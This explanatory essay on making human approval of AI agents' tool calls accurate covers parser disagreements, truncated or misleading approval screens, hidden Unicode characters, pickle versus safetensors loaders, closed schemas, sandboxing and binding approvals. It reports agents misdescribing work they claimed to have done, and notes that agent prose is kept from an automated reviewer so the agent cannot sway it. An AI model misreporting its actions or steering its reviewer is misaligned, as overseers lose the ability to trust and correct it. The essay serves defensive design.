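The operating system passes the list to `cat` unchanged, so the file name remains one item. Databases similarly let the developer write the query in advance with a placeholder for the customer's name. The program supplies the name separately, so the apostrophe in O'Brien can't end a quoted string in the SQL early.

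A list of arguments fixes where each one begins and ends, but not what the program will do with it. Programs interpret some arguments as options, and if the program is a shell, it may parse an argument as another command. Lists also can't express everything a coding agent legitimately uses a shell for, such as feeding one program's output into another. They work best for tools with a narrow purpose.

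### Rejecting ambiguity and parsing once

The simplest way to prevent two programs from reading the same JSON differently is to reject ambiguous messages on arrival. If the shop rejects repeated names, unknown fields and integers outside the safe range, it no longer matters how the review page and the executor would have handled them. But the check needs a parser that reports these problems, because if the parser silently keeps only the last value, the check can't tell that a name was repeated. Trail of Bits published a stricter wrapper for Go's older parser that has to parse each message twice and still can't detect two identically spelled names. The check also catches only the ambiguities its developer anticipated, and few developers would have anticipated the second flaw in the MCP toolkit.

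Parsing once is more general. One program parses the proposal into a value v, and both the screen and the executor work from v without going back to the text. Even if the original message has many possible readings, the clerk and the executor get the same one. The first condition for match then depends only on whether the screen shows different values differently.

This guarantees agreement, but the shared reading can still be wrong. If the single parser uses doubles, the order number from the earlier example becomes 9007199254740992 for everyone. The clerk sees the order that the shop will refund and has a chance to notice that it's the wrong one. Preventing the error still requires sending the number as a string or using an exact parser.

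Parsing only once is also difficult in a real system, because the review page runs in a browser, the executor runs on a server, and a paused run may be stored in a database overnight. Each move between them requires serializing the data and parsing it again. The shop can get most of the benefit by having the first program write new text from v and discard the original. The new text contains each name once, and the program can write long numbers as strings. For the clerk, the server can send a finished sentence for the browser to display, so the browser never handles the order number as a number.

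The rewriting has to happen before the review. Envoy's gateway also produced clean new text, but an earlier program might already have checked the old text. Similar concerns seem to have influenced saml2, another Ruby library for SAML. RubyGems' *saml2 1.0.0* lists among the library's aims signing or validating a message without repeatedly serializing and re-parsing it.

Using the same parser everywhere, which Trail of Bits also recommends, is a weaker form of this idea. It works as long as the versions and settings match, but a browser and a Python server can't easily share a parser.

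### The cost to existing programs

The main objection to strict parsing is that it breaks working programs. The first internet standard for JSON recommended unique names but didn't require them. Douglas Crockford, who wrote the standard, said in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013) that in a perfect world "we would change the SHOULD to MUST, but we can't". He suggested that parsers reject repeated names or, failing that, always keep the last value. The 2017 standard describes what parsers do with repeated names but doesn't impose this rule.

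Go's developers faced the same problem. In *encoding/json*, a proposal to add a strict option to Go's existing JSON package, dsnet considered it "too late" to make the package reject repeated names for everyone. Go's developers eventually wrote a second package that rejects repeated names, which the old one permits, according to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*. *encoding/json/v2 Waited Five and a Half Years to Become Go’s Default* recounts that the new package took that long to go from its first private draft to being on by default in Go 1.27. Programs that use the old package keep its behaviour until somebody changes them.

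The objection is strong for a general-purpose library, whose developers can't know who relies on its quirks, but much weaker for an agent's tool calls. The shop defines `refund_order` itself, and no old program depends on sending it the same field twice. If the model produces an ambiguous call, the framework can return an error and let the model try again, which takes a few seconds. Changing `order_id` from a number to a string would take more work, because the shop would have to update every tool that uses it and convert any refunds still waiting for approval.

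## What the reviewer's screen leaves out

If the shop parses each proposal only once, the clerk's screen and the executor work from the same values. But the clerk sees only how the screen displays those values, and information can disappear at this stage in four ways. The screen may shorten a long text. It may hide some characters or show others out of their stored order. A value may refer to something else, such as a file, whose contents the screen doesn't show. Or the clerk may be reading the agent's summary instead of the proposal.

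### Shortened text

Suppose the agent proposes refunds on twelve orders, and the approval card lists the first three and adds "and 9 more". A proposal with the same first three orders and nine different ones would produce an identical card, although the shop would refund different customers. This violates the first condition for match. So does a screen that prints only the first 80 characters of a command, because two commands that differ only after the 80th character look the same.

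The clerk can at least see from the words "and 9 more" that the list is incomplete. If the list stopped after the third order, the clerk would reasonably take it for the whole proposal.

On any card of fixed size, some different proposals must look identical, because only a limited number of texts fit in 80 characters and proposals can be of any length. The designer can let the card grow, though the clerk will then take longer to read it, or refuse proposals that don't fit.

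When an application offers to install a tool server on the user's own computer with a single click, the Model Context Protocol requires it to show the exact command "without truncation", along with all its arguments, and to wait for explicit approval (Delimarsky, 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*). The rule doesn't cover ordinary tool calls. Delimarsky also warns that a command shown in full may still be written to look legitimate.

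### Characters that a screen hides or reorders

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, and a screen turns the numbers into shapes. The order on the screen can legitimately differ from the stored order, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and often appear beside English words or numerals. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has rules for mixing directions. It also has invisible control characters that let a writer override them, so letters stored as a, b, c can appear as c, b, a.

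*Trojan Source*, which Boucher and Anderson disclosed in 2021, showed how this affects source code. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run, reads characters in their stored order. Most languages accept the control characters inside quoted strings and inside comments, which the compiler ignores. The characters can also change how code outside the string or comment is displayed, so a reviewer may see a comment where the compiler reads an instruction, or the reverse. Boucher and Anderson demonstrated the problem in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust. They also examined lookalike characters, such as the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н, which look the same in most fonts and can make two different functions appear to have the same name.

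Parsing once doesn't help here, because only the reviewer sees something different. The stored text is correct, and every program reads it the same way.

Boucher and Anderson contacted nineteen companies and organisations and gave them 99 days before publication. Nine committed to a patch. The responses differed mainly over which program should deal with the problem:

- Rust's compiler now reports an error when it finds the control characters in their raw form, and the C compiler GCC warns about their misuse by default.
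- LLVM, another compiler project, put its checks in a separate code-checking tool because of concerns about speed.
- The Java team considered it a problem for editors to solve.
- GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and the editor Visual Studio Code now make the characters visible, and the editor Emacs highlights suspicious uses.

Boucher and Anderson see compilers as the long-term solution, because a compiler that rejects the text protects everyone downstream, while a fix in an editor protects only the people who use that editor. They suggest rejecting only control characters whose effect isn't properly closed off within the comment or string, since a total ban would penalize people who write in right-to-left languages. The refund shop could similarly reject control characters in order numbers, which never need them, but allow them in customers' notes, since a note in Hebrew might.

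There is little evidence that anyone used the technique for attacks before 2021. GitHub searched more than a billion code changes for suspicious patterns and found 7,444, of which 98.8% were false alarms. The rest included deliberately obscured code that wasn't necessarily malicious. Replacing a human reviewer with a model wouldn't automatically remove the problem. *Trojan Source*, the researchers' announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper, traces the idea to their earlier work, in which similar characters confused machine-learning systems for translation and content filtering.

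### References to things that aren't on the screen

An approval card may show the full command `python3 setup.py` and still tell the reviewer almost nothing, because the command runs whatever is in the file `setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files. Uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the user had let actions through without any prompt. The paper concludes that frequent and uninformative prompts push people toward allowing everything. Because these counts cover only reported problems, they can't show what share of all prompts are uninformative.

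Identifiers cause a milder version of the same problem. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's current specification, suggests that a tool that has to remember something should return a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket, which the model includes in later calls. The specification advises developers to keep internal details out of handles. This makes handles harder to guess, but it also means a reviewer can't tell what is in the basket from `bsk_a1b2c3`, even when the screen shows it accurately.

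The obvious remedy is to look up the reference and show its contents. This works well for a basket with four items, but a script may be thousands of lines long and run other scripts, so the screen would have to shorten the text again. The contents can also change after approval, which requires a separate safeguard.

File names are references too. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* that six coding assistants could change a different file from the one named to the user, and that several approval dialogs hid the difference. Amazon, Cursor and Google released fixes. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but not released a fix by publication.

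Anthropic closed the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. It reasoned that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, must first confirm that they trust the directory they are working in, and that the user in Wiz's scenario had then also approved the edit. Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information, but accepted that how to divide responsibility between tool and user is a question of design philosophy.

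Current versions of Claude Code warn about such edits. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report arrived, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The published accounts don't resolve the discrepancy.

Wiz has the better argument on the narrower question of whether the prompt matches the action. A user's trust in a directory might justify letting the agent edit files there without asking. But if the tool does ask and names the wrong file, the user's answer is about a different edit from the one the agent would make.

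### Summaries written by the agent

An agent's summary, such as "Remove the discount codes that expired last year", is much easier to read than the database query it describes, but the executor runs only the query. Nothing guarantees that the two match, and the same model wrote both. If the model has misunderstood the request, the summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding, and a customer's email that misled the model may have influenced the summary too.

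Users report false accounts of this general kind. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. The search found 6,623 reported failures, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the agent had misdescribed its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

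The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of agents' statements. People choose what to post on Reddit, and they are more likely to post about striking failures. Coding-focused communities were among the largest and most active. The language model's labels usually matched human judgements, but it missed about a third of the failures. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, and the answers had almost no relation to how often each failure appeared on Reddit. The 679 complaints concern work that an agent said it had already done, whereas a summary on an approval card describes work it is about to do. The complaints show that agents' descriptions of their actions can be false, but they don't measure how often approval summaries are wrong.

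Some developers keep such descriptions from the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse at catching overreaching actions when it received both kinds of text. The drawback of removing them is that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

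A human clerk still needs something readable. The shop's own code can produce it from the action itself.

### What the Model Context Protocol asks for

The current specification, dated July 28, 2026, recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks. Applications should also ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, make clear which tools the model can use, and indicate when it uses one. The specification also recommends that there always be a person who can refuse a call.

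All of these recommendations are marked SHOULD rather than MUST, and the protocol doesn't require any particular form of interaction, so an application that shows the user nothing can still conform. The recommendation about inputs also appears in an earlier version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024).

An application could follow the recommendation and still lose information in most of the ways described above. Inputs are the arguments of a call, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the specification contains no instruction to show what an argument refers to. It also doesn't require applications to show long inputs in full or make invisible characters visible.

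It is firmer about tool descriptions. A tool's developer can attach annotations describing its behavior, and applications MUST treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An approval card that repeats the developer's assurance that a tool is harmless has the same weakness as one that repeats the agent's summary.

### Accurate screens and inattentive readers

Developers can test whether a display is faithful, meaning accurate and complete in what matters, by comparing what the screen shows with what the executor does. Testing whether reviewers understand the display requires experiments with people, and a reviewer who could understand it may still not read it.

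Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports an experiment in which the descriptions were accurate and easy to read. In the experiment, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Each request described an action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the eighteen actions went beyond what the task called for.

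Thirty-four of the participants had to decide on every action. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went too far, or 40.3%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all eighteen decisions, about eight seconds each.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the rate falls to about a third, but the remaining approvals include those of 12 people who let the assistant read private messages. The participants also risked nothing, since the assistant had no access to real accounts. The experiment shows that clear descriptions don't guarantee that people will hold an agent to its task, but it can't show how many participants misunderstood a request and how many didn't mind.

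Two older experiments, neither involving AI, used errors that nobody would want. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard and colleagues (2020) set up a realistic polling place with real voting machines modified to print one wrong choice on each paper ballot. There were 241 participants. Without prompting, 40% looked over their printed ballot and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Spoken instructions to check the ballot and a written list of the candidates to vote for both improved these rates. The wrong choice was clearly legible, so the failure was one of attention. A voter checks one ballot against choices made minutes earlier, whereas a clerk may face dozens of proposals a day without knowing what each should contain.

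*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems* (AlZomai et al., 2008) studied a task closer to approving a refund. Customers of a simulated bank received a text message with the details of a payment and a code to authorize it. When the experimenters changed five or more digits of the destination account number, 21% of the altered payments went through, compared with 61% when they changed only one. This suggests that a clerk could easily miss an order number that is off by one digit, even on an accurate screen. The experiment altered only account numbers, though, and a screen that showed the customer's name or a picture of the broken lamp might do better.

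Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides direct evidence for coding agents. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

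In an experiment by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

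The planted command was visible, so a more faithful display wouldn't have helped these testers. But they weren't working on their own code, and people with something at stake might be more careful. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed in other ways from those tested early. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with automated review, so an independent replication would be valuable. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

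In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of the 203 developers who use coding agents said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the others, which is not a reliable difference. Only a fifth of all respondents log or audit what their agents do. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey can't show how many harmful actions they let through. It does suggest that a company shouldn't assume developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully.

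Developers who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without much scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, although careful developers may also be more likely to read diffs. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often considered whether a result visibly worked when deciding whether to check it further. The clerk who approves a refund can't do this because there is no result yet.

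## Limiting what a proposal can express

The refund call fits on a small card because only the order and the amount can vary. A script can vary without limit, and a full description of what it does may not fit on any screen. Developers can therefore make review easier by designing a proposal format that limits what the agent can propose.

Limiting what a message can express is a general principle of language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that designers should treat the messages a program accepts as a language and keep that language as simple as possible. They wrote mainly about network software, but the argument applies to any program that reads untrusted messages.

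### The argument for weak languages

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An input acts as a program for whatever reads it, because it influences what the reader computes.
2. No general method can determine what every program in a powerful language will do.
3. A receiver should therefore accept the weakest language that does the job.

The first premise comes from how attackers work. They look for features and bugs in the receiving program that a message can trigger, then combine them much as a programmer combines instructions. Rails servers that built objects from YAML in a web request are an example of such a program.

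One objection to LangSec's premise is that it makes every input a program, even the number 40. The test used earlier for pickle and Lisp avoids this problem because it measures how far a message determines which functions run, beyond those the reader's author built in. The premise is broader because a parser bug can give even plain data unintended influence. It is most useful as a claim about degree, since some formats give the sender far more influence than others.

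The second premise rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever issue a refund. If the shop had such a checker, it could take any computation P that can't issue refunds itself and write a program that runs P and then refunds order 1042. That program issues a refund only if P finishes, so the checker would also determine whether P finishes. Doing this for every computation is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it. The same reasoning applies to deleting a file or sending an email.

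Despite the theorem, a checker can still give correct answers about many particular programs. It can also refuse any program it can't decide, though it will then refuse some harmless ones. A time limit makes the question answerable in principle, since the checker could run the program for ten seconds and watch, but this defeats the purpose of reviewing the program before it runs.

Some dangerous formats get their power from the code they can call, rather than from the language itself. The pickle machine, for instance, can call Python functions. A loader that blocks those functions leaves a much simpler language.

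Sassaman and colleagues treat computational power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as access to files. They rank languages by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies them by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them. Formats with fixed lengths are near the bottom, languages with nested structures, such as JSON, are higher, and languages that can express any computation are at the top. An algorithm can determine whether two grammars accept exactly the same texts for the simpler classes, but not in general for the more powerful ones, where developers therefore have no sure way to confirm that two parsers agree.

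SQL moved up this hierarchy when its designers added recursive queries, which let it express any computation. Sassaman and colleagues recommend that each application define the small part of SQL it needs and generate a parser for that part alone.

Using JSON as a good example exposes a weakness in the argument. Two JSON parsers can accept exactly the same texts and still interpret a repeated name or a long order number differently. A simple grammar determines which messages are valid, but a match also requires both programs to get the same values from them.

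A simple message can also have drastic effects. If the shop had a tool named `refund_all_orders` that took no arguments, the language of its calls would be about as simple as a language can be, yet one call could refund every order. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that a provably correct parser "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable".

The principle also conflicts with Postel's law, an old rule of internet engineering that programs should be liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues argue that this leniency helps different programs work together but makes parsing less consistent. As with repeated names in JSON, the shop loses little by being strict, because it writes the code at both ends of its refund call.

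Despite these objections, a weak language lets a developer establish facts about every possible message in advance, though it doesn't make actions safe.

### Safetensors, a format for numbers only

Saving machine-learning models is one case where a weak format can replace a powerful one. A trained model consists mostly of tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. Developers commonly saved them with pickle, which can call functions, although storing arrays doesn't require that ability. In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only the arrays and a description of them.

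The Safetensors documentation specifies a length, a header in JSON and then the raw numbers. A file containing just the refund amounts 40 and 25 could look like this, with the first and last parts written in hexadecimal:

```
3c 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
{"amounts":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}
00 00 20 42 00 00 c8 41
```

The real file has no line breaks. Its first eight bytes contain the number 60, the length of the header. The header describes a tensor named `amounts`, which holds two 32-bit floating-point numbers and occupies bytes 0 to 8 of the data after the header. The last eight bytes of the file are the two numbers.

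To load the file, a reader parses the header, confirms that two four-byte numbers fill the stated range, and copies them. Nothing in the format can name a function or class to use. The text `F32` determines how the reader interprets the bytes, but only by selecting from a short list that the reader's author wrote. The name `amounts` is only a label, and any free-form notes in the header must be plain strings. Every valid safetensors file is therefore data by the earlier test, including files that nobody has inspected.

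Code that reads such a format can still have bugs. Hugging Face and two other organizations commissioned an outside audit of the safetensors library. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution, but did find imprecise parts of the specification. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) describes loosely specified JSON behaviour that could cause parsers to interpret the same file differently, a problem that also affects tool calls.

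The auditors also found that a tool for converting PyTorch models could run arbitrary code. A converter has to read the old format before it can write the new one, so the shop should use an isolated machine if it converts its paused refunds from pickle to plain JSON.

The main drawback of safetensors is that it can't store the custom Python objects that some models include. *SECURITY.md*, the security policy of the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes safetensors as the safest option but the most restricted in what it supports. The format is widely used despite this restriction. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that it is now the default for distributing models on the company's site, and that the format's developers are working with the PyTorch team on possible use in PyTorch itself.

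### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's developers kept pickle for their existing files but wrote a loader that accepts only part of the format. Developers select this loader by setting `weights_only=True`. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the loader looks up each name in a fixed dictionary instead of importing whatever the file specifies. It also limits which types of object a file can modify.

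This loader became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki told developers that files containing plain tensors would load as before, but files containing whole model objects would now fail. The announcement illustrates the danger of ordinary pickle loading with an incident in which a ByteDance intern reportedly planted malicious code in model checkpoints.

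A safetensors reader has no operation for calling a function named in the file, whereas the restricted loader does and is safe only if every check around that operation is correct. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.3. According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, so developers who followed the official advice were exposed too.

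A second vulnerability, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026, about nine months after the first. By then, the restricted loader was already the default. The loader didn't properly validate some instructions or the declared size of stored data. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that a crafted file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 corrected the validation. An allowlist of functions can't protect against a flaw like this, because a file can corrupt memory without naming a forbidden function.

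PyTorch's current documentation, *Serialization semantics*, is more cautious. It warns that the restricted loader doesn't protect against denial of service (files that exhaust or crash the program) and that memory corruption may still be possible. The restricted loader is still far safer than ordinary pickle, but developers of a less expressive format have fewer checks to get right.

### How PickleBall derives an allowlist

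A single allowlist for all models also causes practical problems. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that contained only pickle models. In 15.4% of them, at least one model failed to load with PyTorch's restricted loader. Some libraries disable the loader so that their own models will work, which removes the protection for everyone who uses those libraries.

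PickleBall instead generates a separate allowlist for each kind of model. Harmless files produced by a library should need only the classes and functions that rebuild that library's objects, and a program can find most of these in the library's source code.

Suppose the shop wants to load a pickled `Refund`, which contains an order number and a `Money` object. PickleBall would analyse the source code as follows:

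1. It begins with `Refund`, the class the shop expects, and allows files to import it.
2. It looks up the types of the class's attributes and finds `Money`. It would also add any subclasses of `Refund`.
3. If `Money` has a `__reduce__` method that rebuilds it by calling `make_money`, PickleBall allows files to import and call that function.
4. It examines the types of the function's arguments in the same way, and continues until it finds no new classes.

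Nothing connects `Refund` to `QueuedEmail`, so the email class never gets onto the list. PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call, and the second is much shorter. If a file imports something that isn't on the import list, the loader replaces it with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A harmless model with unusual but unused metadata can therefore still load.

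Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They compared it with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, which flag suspicious files instead of restricting what they can do. ModelScan searches a file for functions on a blocklist. ModelTracer loads the file and monitors it for suspicious activity.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 |
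|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 (100%) |

Both restricted loaders stopped every malicious model but also refused many harmless ones, while the scanners accepted more of both kinds. PickleBall wrongly refused 51 harmless models. Of these, 44 belonged to two families of image-recognition models, and most were refused because their files referred to classes by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded 182 of the other 189 harmless models, or 96%. The overall share of harmless models it loaded therefore depends heavily on which libraries the researchers included.

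Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the 84 malicious models, so the test set may lack attacks that those projects couldn't detect. This gap matters less for an allowlist, which doesn't depend on knowing the attacks in advance. Five libraries also needed manual changes to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them.

PickleBall's lists are also longer than necessary. For most of the libraries, the models called only two functions, while the list allowed 61. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine permitted functions or give them harmful arguments, though they knew of no such attack.

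### Pickle's prevalence and newer scanners

The same study found that 44.9% of popular models used pickle in March 2025. That figure counts repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads that contain a pickle model, even if they also offer a safetensors copy. About a fifth of the models were available only as pickles.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, compared with 44.9% in the earlier study. *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier study included older ones, so the difference doesn't measure a decline over time. The figures do suggest that new projects are choosing other formats while old files remain in use.

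Those files still need scanning, and scanners do not reliably distinguish harmless calls from harmful ones. In a test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle machine without carrying out its dangerous operations, then analyses how the file would use each function. On their benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues assembled the benchmark themselves, so results on other collections may be less favourable.

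In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) describe ModelShield, which runs each model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system. They scanned 145,000 recently uploaded models and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 3,500. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of these. ModelShield can't detect malicious code that stays inactive during the test, so the true number may be higher.

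Scanners are useful for files in a format that the recipient didn't choose. The shop designs its own tool calls, so it can exclude most dangerous messages from the start.

### Closed schemas for an agent's tools

A developer can apply the same principle to an agent by giving it a fixed set of tools and a strict schema for each one. For `refund_order`, the schema could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
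  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[1-9][0-9]{0,18}$"},
    "amount_usd": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The order number is a string of up to 19 digits, which avoids the rounding problem. It can't begin with a zero, so each number can be written only one way. The last line rejects any field that the schema doesn't mention, including a `$type` field that some later program might interpret. JSON Schema would otherwise accept such fields.

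This language allows about 5 × 10^21 different proposals, all of which refund a whole number of dollars, from 1 to 500, on one order. The developer can therefore write one template for the approval card and test it at the limits. Even without predicting the agent's behaviour, the developer knows that no valid message can request 501 dollars or refund two orders.

The schema still can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund or prevent the agent from proposing 100 refunds of $500 each. Those checks need the order records and a running total.

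A single permissive field can undo the benefit of an otherwise strict schema. If the shop adds a `command` field that the executor passes to a shell, the agent can propose anything the shell can do. A free-text `reason` field is fairly harmless if the shop only stores and displays it, but becomes riskier if another language model reads it and acts on it. A developer therefore has to trace each field to every program that interprets it.

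Schemas limit plain values. If a system also has to restore objects, an allowlist of classes, such as the one LangChain added, can limit those in a similar way. But the allowlist controls only which classes a message can name. If the shop's checkpoints legitimately contain queued emails, `QueuedEmail` has to be on the list, and anyone who can alter a checkpoint can still make the shop send mail during loading.

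PyTorch's documentation similarly says that once a developer adds a function to PyTorch's own list, a file can call it during loading. The safest classes to allow are those that only hold values. The shop could rewrite `QueuedEmail` so that loading it sends nothing, and have separate code send the mail after approval.

### When agents need to write code

The strongest objection to fixed tools is that agents can do much more when they write code. Suppose a manager asks the shop's agent to refund 10% of every November order that included a faulty lamp. With `refund_order` alone, the agent might have to propose 300 separate calls. In Python, it could write:

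```python
for order in orders_containing("lamp", month="2026-11"):
    refund_order(order.id, round(order.total_usd * 0.10))
```

The code is shorter and probably less prone to copying errors. It also lets the agent combine tools in ways the developers didn't foresee. If the developers instead add a new tool for each unusual request, they will be tempted to add one that runs arbitrary commands, which would make the fixed language a powerful one. SQL grew under similar pressure.

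But the two lines don't show which customers will get money or how much, the facts that matter most to a reviewer. Both depend on what the order records contain when the code runs.

The shop can keep most of the advantage by letting the agent's code calculate refunds but not issue them. The agent can use a powerful language to work out the refunds, but its proposal is limited to a list of ordinary `refund_order` calls. The code runs in a sandbox with read-only access to the orders and returns this list. The host reads the list as plain data and checks every call against the schema. The clerk then reviews the complete list, with its total and largest amounts, and the executor processes it without running the agent's code again.

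This arrangement works when the agent can plan all its actions in advance. It works badly for an agent that repairs software, because the agent has to change a file, run the tests and use the result to decide what to do next. Its proposals have to be programs, and a fixed list of calls would prevent much of its work. The objection therefore holds for this kind of agent, but a company can still require narrow, typed calls for a few consequential steps, such as releasing software to customers or using a password, and allow free-form code elsewhere.

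For a refund call, the schema guarantees limits that hold for every proposal, so the clerk only has to judge whether this refund is appropriate. For a script, a careful reviewer may recognize familiar code and catch obvious mistakes, but Rice's theorem rules out a checking tool that gives the right answer for every script. The reviewer may also approve code whose effects depend on data that nobody has seen yet.

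### What isolation adds

Isolation doesn't require anyone to predict what code will do. A script in a sandbox with no payment credentials or network connection can't issue a refund, whatever the script contains. In the notation used for match, isolation limits the effect e(x, s) for every message x, so it also protects against messages the reviewer misunderstood. PyTorch's security policy recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment.

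A sandbox's protection depends on how few permissions the code has. If the shop puts payment credentials in the sandbox, the code can refund the wrong customer without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. A spending limit would reduce the damage but wouldn't ensure that the right customer gets the money. The host also has to read results from the sandbox, and smolagents' use of pickle showed that reading them unsafely can remove the protection.

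Isolating code also makes it possible to record what it does, though the record can be hard to interpret. Ali and Case point out that an ordinary sandbox log doesn't show whether the model, the surrounding framework or the environment caused an action. ModelShield therefore links each request to the operation that triggered it. A reviewer needs similar information to learn from a trial run of an agent's script.

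## Tying an approval to the exact action approved

The closed schema accepts refunds of both 40 and 400 dollars, so it can't catch a database administrator who changes one amount to the other after the clerk has approved the refund. The executor can detect the change only if the approval is tied to the amount.

Binding means tying an approval to one exact action, so that it authorizes no other. Kodathala and colleagues add a second requirement, that someone who has compromised the agent can't produce the approval. A "yes" typed into a chat fails this requirement if the agent can also write to that chat, even if the message names the exact action.

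### What an approval can attach to

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an approval normally applies to a single tool call, identified by its call ID. If the application passes `always_approve=True`, the approval also applies to every later call to the same tool until the run ends. Rejections can be extended in the same way. The saved run state includes these standing decisions, in the JavaScript version too, according to OpenAI's Chinese-language guide *人机协作*.

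A standing approval is reasonable for a tool that looks up delivery dates. With a standing approval for `refund_order`, a clerk who meant to approve a 40-dollar refund would also have approved a 500-dollar refund on any order the agent chose later in the run.

A call ID is much narrower, but it is only a label for whatever call the saved run contains under it. One call can also include several actions. In the JavaScript toolkit, a single approval can cover a batch of operations on a computer screen, such as moving the pointer and then clicking.

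An approval can also attach to the call's full content, meaning the function's name and all its arguments. The table shows what happens under each arrangement after the clerk approves a $40 refund on order 1042.

| What the approval attaches to | A new call refunding order 1043 | The approved call, changed to $400 | A new call identical to the approved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's name, for the rest of the run | Runs | Runs | Runs |
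| The call ID | Needs approval | Runs | Needs approval |
| The content | Needs approval | Needs approval | Runs |
| The call ID and the content, for one use | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |

The last column matters because agents sometimes propose the same action twice. If the payment provider responds slowly, the agent may propose the same refund again. An approval tied only to the refund's content would cover both requests, and the customer would be paid twice.

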